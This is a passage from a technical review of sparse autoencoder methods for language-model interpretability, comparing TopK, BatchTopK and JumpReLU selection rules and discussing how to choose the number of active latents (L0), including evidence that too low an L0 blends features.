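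The token with the original values is token B from the earlier BatchTopK example, where its number of active latents depended on the other tokens in the batch. With the threshold, it has no active latents in any batch.

The average L0 should now be close to k, but it need not equal k. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the threshold comes from statistics collected during training. BatchTopK SAEs with k = 20 had an average L0 of 19.0 on Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma 2 2B, measured on text from the corpus that supplied the training data.

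The conversion also works for TopK. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with a modified TopK and k = 50. They then gave each SAE a threshold that lets an average of 50 latents through on the training data. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses two of the released SAEs, which have shared thresholds of about 0.36 (32,768 latents) and 0.33 (131,072 latents).

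He, Shu and colleagues wanted to set L0 directly during training but have each latent respond independently afterwards. Under TopK, a latent can be off merely because others are stronger, which makes it harder to tell what the latent responds to. This also complicates experiments that deliberately change an activation, because strengthening one latent can push another out of the top k. With a threshold, a latent is active whenever its own pre-activation exceeds that threshold.

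A shared threshold still has BatchTopK's drawback of holding faint and strong features to the same cut-off.

### What the conversion costs

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of switching rules. They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 64 on Gemma 2 2B, then tested each with a fixed count of 64 active latents and with a threshold that gives an average of 64.

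For the TopK SAE, the explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511 under the threshold. They consider this insignificant, but the unexplained variance grew by about 5%, from 0.1423 to 0.1489, which is as large as many of the gaps between methods in the previous section. A likely reason is that the threshold gives some tokens many more than 64 active latents, and the TopK SAE was never trained to reconstruct from so many.

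In this test, the BatchTopK SAE did only slightly better with the threshold than with exactly 64 latents on every token, by 0.0013. Letting the count vary between tokens, which is supposed to be BatchTopK's main advantage, therefore helped little when using the trained SAE. Any larger benefit would have to come from its effect on what the SAE learns during training.

### How L0 drifts on unfamiliar data

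A threshold that gives the right average L0 on the training data may give a different average on other data. One possible cause is a change in the scale of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, rescale all activations from a site by the same constant, so differences in length between texts remain. If activations in a new kind of text are 10% longer, most pre-activations also rise by about 10%, ignoring the biases, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold of 1.8 to about 1.64. If a typical token has 50 latents above 1.8 and another 6 between 1.64 and 1.8, L0 rises from 50 to 56.

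Rescaling each activation separately prevents this. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1, so activations that differ only in length get the same code, even with a threshold. This discards the original length. L0 can still change if the new text contains different concepts. For example, a concept that the dictionary covers poorly might produce many middling pre-activations and few high ones, which would lower L0.

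Two groups have measured L0 on text that differs from the training data. He, Shu and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compares L0 on held-out samples of the training mixture with L0 on Wikipedia articles, for BatchTopK SAEs with k = 64 on every layer of two models. These SAEs must have been using a threshold, because BatchTopK's training rule would have kept an average of no more than 64 active features per token.

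| SAEs | Set k | L0 on familiar text | L0 on new text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, long documents | 50 | 50 | 55 | +10% |
| BatchTopK on Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | 64 | 68.9 | 70.5 | +2% |
| BatchTopK on Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | 64 | 64.6 | 69.4 | +7% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the excess over 64 was already present on familiar text, so it comes more from an imperfect threshold than from the new data. On Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the excess appeared only on the Wikipedia articles.

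The extra latents did not have a consistent effect on reconstruction. On Qwen2.5-7B, explained variance rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. The Llama Scope SAEs' error on the last 1,024 tokens of the long documents was 12% higher than on the training data, even though more latents were active.

L0 can also stay stable when the model changes. He, Shu and colleagues ran their residual-stream SAEs on chats with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and saw no significant rise in L0 or delta LM loss, except at the last layer.

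The measured drift is therefore 10% or less, which would rarely matter to someone reading a token's active latents. But these tests used ordinary documents and chats, and the changes on individual tokens could be larger than the averages.

A fixed count prevents L0 from drifting, but it can force in weak latents or leave out strong ones, on unfamiliar data as on familiar text. This follows from the selection rule, and these studies did not measure how often it happens on new data. L0 can't reveal the problem, because it is k on every token. With a threshold, an unusual L0 is at least a sign that the data differ from the training set.

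### Changing k after training

Someone with a trained SAE may want fewer active latents for easier reading, or more for a better reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested such changes by training SAEs with one value of k and running them with another, k′.

As k′ rises towards k, the error falls. It keeps falling for values slightly above k, as Makhzani and Frey also found in 2013. At higher values, the error rises substantially, although the language model's prediction loss worsens less. Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to the training value of k.

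An additional latent can increase the error. For example, take two decoder directions, d₁ and d₂, of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6, and suppose that the activation is d₁. If each encoder direction matches its decoder direction and the biases are zero, the two pre-activations are 1 and 0.6. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the first latent and the reconstruction is perfect. With k′ = 2, it adds 0.6 d₂, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.36.

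The second latent's pre-activation is high only because its direction overlaps with the first. Training with k = 1 never corrects this, because the loss does not depend on values that TopK discards. The first latents added beyond k more often track something that is present, which would explain the initial improvement.

Other encoders respond differently to a larger k′. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested several kinds of SAE on image activations from the vision model DINOv2. TopK SAEs could again get worse when k′ differed from k. The error of ReLU SAEs levelled off because they ran out of latents with positive values. Only the Matching Pursuit SAE improved steadily as k′ grew, because each step subtracts the part of the remaining error that lies along the chosen direction, which can never raise the error. As the previous section explained, though, the extra latents may not track real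 features.

### Replacing TopK with a threshold

Gao and colleagues also replaced TopK with a single threshold θ after training and varied θ to get different average L0 values. The threshold gave the same error as TopK when L0 was below the training value, but did worse when L0 was above it.

The spread of counts probably explains the difference. Suppose an SAE trained with k = 32 runs with a threshold that gives an average of 48 active latents per token. Some tokens may have 30 and others 100. If the error rises increasingly fast beyond 32, the tokens with 100 add more error than the tokens with 30 save. TopK with k′ = 48 avoids these extremes.

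SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty gave the same curve with either rule. Gao and colleagues also found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty that gave a similar L0. This makes sense because a weaker penalty shrinks the latents' values less, and the cut-off then removes the weak latents.

### Training for several values of k

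Gao and colleagues' remedy is Multi-TopK, which adds up the losses for two values of k:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the squared error of the reconstruction from the k largest latents. With k = 32, the SAE reconstructs each activation once from 32 latents and once from 128, and the second error has an eighth of the weight of the first. In the example with two overlapping directions, the second term would include the error of 0.36, so lowering the misleading pre-activation of 0.6 would now reduce the loss.

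With this loss, the error kept falling as k′ rose over the whole tested range. The threshold and TopK curves nearly coincided, so the same SAE could run with a fixed or a variable count with almost the same reconstruction error. At k itself, Multi-TopK did slightly worse than ordinary TopK.

Balagansky and colleagues extend the idea to every count up to a maximum K. Their HierarchicalTopK loss is

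loss = (1/K) × (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

where x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j largest latents. Each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more latent's contribution, so a running sum produces all of them in a single pass. The strongest latent appears in all K terms and the weakest in only one, which favors putting as much as possible into the first few.

They trained one such SAE with K = 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At L0 values up to 128, it reconstructed as well as or better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately with k = 32, 64 and 128. Using only every eighth term of the loss made no difference. Using only every 64th term made reconstruction worse at L0 values below 128 but better above 128.

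The experiment also shows that more latents almost never activate when k′ is smaller than k. Balagansky and colleagues counted latents that were active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. The TopK, BatchTopK and hierarchical SAEs had similar counts at k′ = 128, but as k′ fell to 64 and 32, the count grew faster for TopK and BatchTopK than for the hierarchical SAE. Some latents in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs presumably rank between 33rd and 128th whenever they are active, so they rarely activate when k′ is 32.

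BatchTopK SAEs handled larger values better. They kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512, probably because some tokens already had more than k active latents during training.

The hierarchical SAE's latents were also about as easy to explain at an L0 of 128 as at 32, according to an automated score. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained with k = 128 than with k = 32. These results all come from one language model, but they suggest that a single SAE could sometimes replace several trained at different sparsity levels.

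### The cost of each rule

Most of the arithmetic in a trained SAE is in the encoder and is the same for all three methods. With 65,536 latents and 2,304-dimensional activations, as in Balagansky and colleagues' experiments, the encoder needs about 151 million multiplications per token. With 128 active latents, a decoder that skips the inactive ones needs only about 0.3 million.

The selection rule comes between these two steps. A threshold takes 65,536 independent comparisons, which a chip can do in parallel. TopK needs a partial sort across all the latents, which finds the k largest values without fully ordering the rest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore describe JumpReLU as more efficient to train than TopK. BatchTopK has to rank a whole batch during training, but once it has a threshold it takes the same amount of compute as JumpReLU.

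An approximate sort removes much of the disadvantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs with a routine that finds most of the largest values but may miss some. It was much faster than exact TopK, and the resulting SAEs performed about equally well.

Training for many values of k with the hierarchical loss takes little extra time. Balagansky and colleagues timed training steps on batches of 64 tokens with 128 active latents. A step took 10.48 milliseconds with Gao and colleagues' TopK code, 9.92 with an optimized version, and 10.05 with the hierarchical loss, which was about 1% slower than the optimized version.

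The difference is largest when someone needs only a few latents, for example to monitor a language model for one concept. With a threshold, checking one latent takes one dot product and one comparison, or 2,304 multiplications in this example. With TopK, the same check takes all 151 million multiplications, because whether the latent is active depends on how it ranks against the other 65,535. A TopK SAE converted to a threshold, like those in Llama Scope, also needs only one dot product and one comparison to check a latent.

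## Is there a correct number of active latents?

Researchers using any of the three methods have to decide how many latents should be active on an average token (the L0). Most papers treat this as a free choice between a shorter code and a more accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE trained far from it learns latents that don't match the language model's features. They also argue that most published SAEs have too few active latents.

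Their argument has four premises:

1. An activation is a sum of directions, one for each feature present.
2. A definite number of features is present on an average token. This is the true L0.
3. An SAE with fewer active latents than the true L0 can lower its error by blending features that tend to occur together.
4. An SAE with more active latents than the true L0 can reach a low error in several ways, and most of them don't match the features.

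The first two are assumptions about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test the other two on synthetic data, where they choose the features. A blog post on the same idea, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, even calls the true L0 the only valid one.

### Why blending lowers the error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two features at right angles, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can activate on each token. Each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction. Feature f₁ occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The true L0, the average number of features present per token, is therefore 1.2. Each feature has the value 1 when present.

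| Directions of the two latents | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.83 f₁ + 0.55 f₂, and f₂ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| f₁ and 0.71 f₁ + 0.71 f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the correct dictionary, which misses one feature whenever both are present. The second row is the blend in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, which does worse when feature 1 is alone but much better when both are present. The third row has one latent for feature 1 and another for the pair. It reconstructs every token perfectly, but no latent tracks feature 2.

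They extend the argument to any number of features at right angles. Suppose training tilts latent i's direction slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. Starting from the correct dictionary, the expected error then changes at the rate

−2 × P(A) × (average of m_i m_j when A happens)

Here A is the event that latent i is on and feature j is present, but the SAE has no room to activate feature j's latent. The values of the two features are m_i and m_j. The rate is negative whenever A can happen, so a small tilt lowers the error. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there.

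### Experiments with known features

The smaller of the two main experiments has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary so that any change had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0, but none of each other's features. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, their latents picked up a negative amount of it. Stronger correlations caused more blending, and uncorrelated features did not blend. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

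These results don't quite match the proof. Both values in the formula are positive, so a positive tilt should help even when the features are uncorrelated, and a negative one should never help. The mismatch is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's biases. A trained SAE can add a missed feature's average contribution to its decoder bias. Blending then helps only if that feature is either more or less common than usual when latent i is on. If this is right, blending requires correlation in practice, but this is a weak condition, since few concepts in language are fully independent.

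The larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct.

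Setting L0 too high can also do serious damage. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post that preceded the paper, describes a similar test with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. An L0 of 6 damaged the latents slightly, but an L0 of 8 ruined most of them. Latents for rare features were damaged more when L0 was too high, and latents for common features when it was too low.

Blended latents would also cause problems when steering a language model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. This would add several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. Negative components could be worse, because the opposite of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs has often been disappointing, but they did not test it.

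### The problem for reconstruction–sparsity curves

For the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the true features and let it use only 5 latents per sample on average. Its squared error over 100,000 samples was 4.88. The trained SAE with the same L0, whose latents were all blends of features, had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower.

A reconstruction–sparsity curve would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the blended one. The same happened at the other tested L0 values below 11. Researchers would reject a training method that always found the true features if they tested it at too low an L0. The problem doesn't arise when L0 is high enough, because the correct dictionary then has almost no error for a blend to reduce.

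The comparisons between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU were mostly decided by differences of a few percent, often at L0 values below 100. If the true L0 is higher, a method with a small lead could be better at finding features or better at blending them, and the reconstruction curves don't show which. They still measure how much of the activation an SAE preserves, which is what matters when a researcher inserts the reconstruction into the language model.

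### Starting too high or too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training on the 50-feature data. They started it at 20 or at 2, moved it steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and then trained for another 5,000 steps. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents.

They suggest that the blends learned at a low L0 are a local minimum, so small changes to the weights don't lead back to the true features. At a high L0, training does not encourage blending in a comparable way. More than 5,000 steps at the correct L0 might have repaired some of the damage, but starting with a high L0 is clearly safer. Makhzani and Frey had already lowered k during training to prevent dead latents, so the same schedule may help with both problems.

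The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50 features, they expected the SAE to learn the 25 most common features, which together have a true L0 of 7.6. SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 did have the cleanest latents, but even these latents included parts of the features that had no latent of their own, because a dictionary that is too small causes blending at any L0.

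### Measuring the similarity of decoder directions

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of blending that doesn't require it. They take the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1, and average its size over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

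Suppose every latent's direction contains a shared feature g with weight γ:

d_i = √(1 − γ²) f_i + γ g

If the features are at right angles, any two such latents have a cosine similarity of γ², or 0.04 when γ = 0.2. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, have an average similarity of about 0.017, so this much blending would stand out. On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest at that L0 when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap.

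A high c_dec can have other causes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) finds that latents with more similar decoder directions tend to have more similar written explanations (a rank correlation of 0.42), so two latents may have similar directions because they track related concepts. Latents with different directions can also track the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have directions at right angles and still always activate together, even in an SAE with no reconstruction error. These problems matter less when c_dec compares SAEs of the same size on the same layer, since related concepts should then raise it by a similar amount in each.

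### Tests on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. The SAEs covered a range of L0 values and were each trained on 500 million tokens. They then compared c_dec with sparse probing results on more than 100 classification tasks.

On the Llama model, c_dec had a clear minimum, much as on synthetic data. On the Gemma layer, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, which contained its minimum. In both cases, sparse probing was most accurate at an L0 of about 200, just above the level below which c_dec rises steeply. For BatchTopK SAEs trained on a billion tokens on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was also lowest at an L0 near 200.

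If 200 is about right, most public SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. The collections described earlier mostly have target L0s of 50 to 160.

The evidence for a precise value is weaker than the evidence that a low L0 does harm. On layer 5 of Gemma, the L0 of 200 comes from the elbow in the c_dec curve, which someone has to locate by judgment, and not from the curve's minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is better at ruling out a bad L0, especially a low one, than at finding the best one. They recommend using it alongside sparse probing when labeled data are available. They think the case for c_dec is strongest for SAEs on biology or chemistry models, which often lack such data.

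Sparse probing may also favor a high L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that a probe can set its own cut-off on a latent's value, so sparse probing does not penalize a latent for being weakly active on tokens where its feature is absent. The peak at 200 may therefore be where the SAE's directions are best, not where its latents switch on and off most accurately.

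Anthropic's team had recommended a lower L0 because it found dense latents at k = 100, a problem that probing would miss. Both findings could be right if some latents need to be active more often and others less often.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU. At low L0 the two behaved similarly, with a high c_dec and poor sparse probing results. JumpReLU's c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300, and above that it rose much less than BatchTopK's did. JumpReLU was also much better at sparse probing when L0 was high.

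They suspect that separate thresholds explain the difference. Raising k in a BatchTopK SAE lowers the threshold for every latent at once, so it detects more faint features but also produces more false positives for strong ones. JumpReLU can lower one latent's threshold without changing the others.

To look for this effect, they projected training activations onto each decoder direction. The projections should be near zero on most tokens for a clean latent and vary more widely for a blended one. For BatchTopK, the spread around zero was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but a second group of projections appeared above 10. They took this as a sign that 750 is too low for some latents and too high for others. If so, a BatchTopK SAE may have no single L0 that suits its whole dictionary.

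The encoder biases fit this account, since they vary much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. A lower bias can substitute for a higher threshold, although it also reduces the latent's value, as in a ReLU SAE. JumpReLU's thresholds also vary more between latents as L0 rises, as expected if different latents need different thresholds.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds, because Anthropic's recipe differs from BatchTopK training in several other ways. Training a JumpReLU SAE with the same recipe but one shared threshold would show how much the separate thresholds contribute.

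Another advantage of JumpReLU on the 50-feature data was that a wide range of sparsity coefficients (λ) gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. This may be because λ acts as a penalty for each active latent. If features have values around 1 when present and 0 otherwise, almost any λ between 0 and 1 selects the same latents. Features in a language model probably vary more in strength, so L0 should follow λ more closely there, and researchers can't count on JumpReLU to find the right L0 by itself.

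### Whether activations have a true L0

The argument depends on the first two premises. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) distinguishes sparsity as a hypothesis about the data from sparsity as a modeling device. If language models really build activations from a few features at a time, the number of features they use is a fact about the models. But if sparsity is only a convenient way to summarize activations, the best number depends on what the summary is for.

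Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restrict their claim to features that are single directions, and they acknowledge that language models represent some concepts as circles. A circle has no obvious correct number of active latents, because reasonable codes for it can use different numbers. Four directions, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly with at most two active latents. A hundred evenly spaced directions can reconstruct any point with one active latent and an error of at most 0.1%.

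Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for a definite number in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, and that the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the data exactly with fewer than K directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K on some inputs. Their K is the maximum for any input, not the average, but under these assumptions it is a property of the data.

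They also show that an SAE too small to hold every feature can still recover the most common ones if its sparsity is appropriate, and simulations suggest that k doesn't have to be exactly right. To test the theory, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn passages of text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Researchers had expected less stability, since a general latent in a small SAE often seems to split into specific ones in a larger SAE.

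Peng and colleagues looked for a latent that detects the prefix "a". As the dictionary grew, the best such latent first got worse, apparently because it had split into latents for longer prefixes, and then improved in the largest SAEs. But the small SAEs had k = 32 and the largest had k = 128. When they used k = 128 for the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too low a k may be the main cause of splitting.

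This is independent evidence, from a different kind of model, that a low k distorts latents, but it does not show that 128 is the right number. It is also a little hard to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that smaller dictionaries need a lower L0, unless 32 was too low even for the small dictionaries.

### When measures of quality disagree

Even if activations have a true L0, the best L0 for a trained SAE may depend on what a researcher wants from it. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that as k rose, simple token patterns became worse at explaining when latents activate. But single latents predicted known concepts better, and switching off a latent changed fewer of the language model's predictions. These trends no longer held when k approached the number of coordinates in the activation.

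The same conflict appears on synthetic data with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SynthSAEBench data a true L0 of 34, although an SAE too small to hold every feature should need fewer active latents. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, latents detected more occurrences of their features but also produced more false positives.

Chanin plotted the two quality scores for these SAEs against L0. For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the F1 score fell steadily as L0 increased, so it was best at 15, the lowest value tested. The alignment between decoder directions and true features rose gently or leveled off. Neither score indicates a correct L0 for these two methods, whereas the 50-feature experiment had a sharp optimum. Matryoshka SAEs did have an F1 peak, at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

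Sparse probing results correlated more strongly with alignment than with F1. For probes that used 16 latents to detect a single feature, the rank correlation was +0.49 with alignment and −0.22 with F1. For probes that detected a combination of features, it was +0.87 with alignment and +0.51 with F1. Choosing L0 by sparse probing therefore mostly selects for good directions. This suits steering, but someone who reads a list of active latents to understand a token may prefer a lower L0 with fewer false positives.

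Some benchmarks are a poor guide for choosing the number of active latents. Chanin found that SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation got worse during training when the test removed 50 or more latents. The most reliable measure he tried was a larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets. Even on that test, an accuracy difference of less than 0.008 between two single runs could be noise when the probes use five latents.

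### Other ways to choose L0

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey's *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats the choice as a problem of data compression. A researcher first decides how much error is acceptable and trains several SAEs that stay within this limit. The next step is to round the latents' values as coarsely as the limit allows, and the last is to pick the SAE whose codes take the fewest bits. The number of bits for each latent comes from how unpredictable its rounded value is:

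H = −(sum over values α of p_α log₂ p_α)

where p_α is the share of tokens on which the latent has value α. Counting only whether a latent is on or off, one latent active on 10% of tokens takes about 0.47 bits per token. Ten latents active on 1% of tokens each take about 0.81 bits together, although they add the same amount to L0. The method therefore considers the size of the dictionary and how it spreads its activity, as well as L0. But it compares only SAEs with similar error. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, this means it can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because changing L0 there also changes the error.

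They tried a more direct approach, adjusting L0 during training to minimize c_dec. Every 100 steps, the procedure changes L0 slightly, measures the effect on c_dec and uses it to set the direction of the next change. L0 starts high and approaches the correct value from above, because even a temporary drop below that value can do lasting damage. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, where c_dec is noisy, responds slowly and hardly changes near its minimum.

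Another option is to avoid depending on one value. In the 20-feature experiment, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* combines the reconstruction errors at an L0 of 4 and an L0 of 8, on either side of the true value of 5:

loss = L(4) + w L(8)

With w = 1, some blending remained, but with w = 20 the SAE recovered every feature. The error at the higher L0 discourages blending, and the error at the lower L0 rules out most of the wrong solutions that a high L0 allows. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK has the same form but gives the larger k an eighth of the weight of the smaller one, so it may do much less to prevent blending. The 20-feature test needed more weight on the higher L0, and nobody knows whether the weights that worked there would work on a language model.

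Other methods choose a separate count for each input. Approximate Feature Activation SAEs, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, assume that the features are nearly orthogonal. The squared length of the activation should then equal the sum of the squared latent values, so the SAE adds latents until the two roughly match. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this method seems to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical, and an extra loss coefficient may still influence the result.

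The adaptive methods described earlier also require this choice. *AdaptiveK* needs a minimum and a maximum k, and the SoftSAE of Stępień and colleagues needs a target average. If these numbers are too low, training still pushes the SAE to blend features on any input that contains more features than the SAE can represent.
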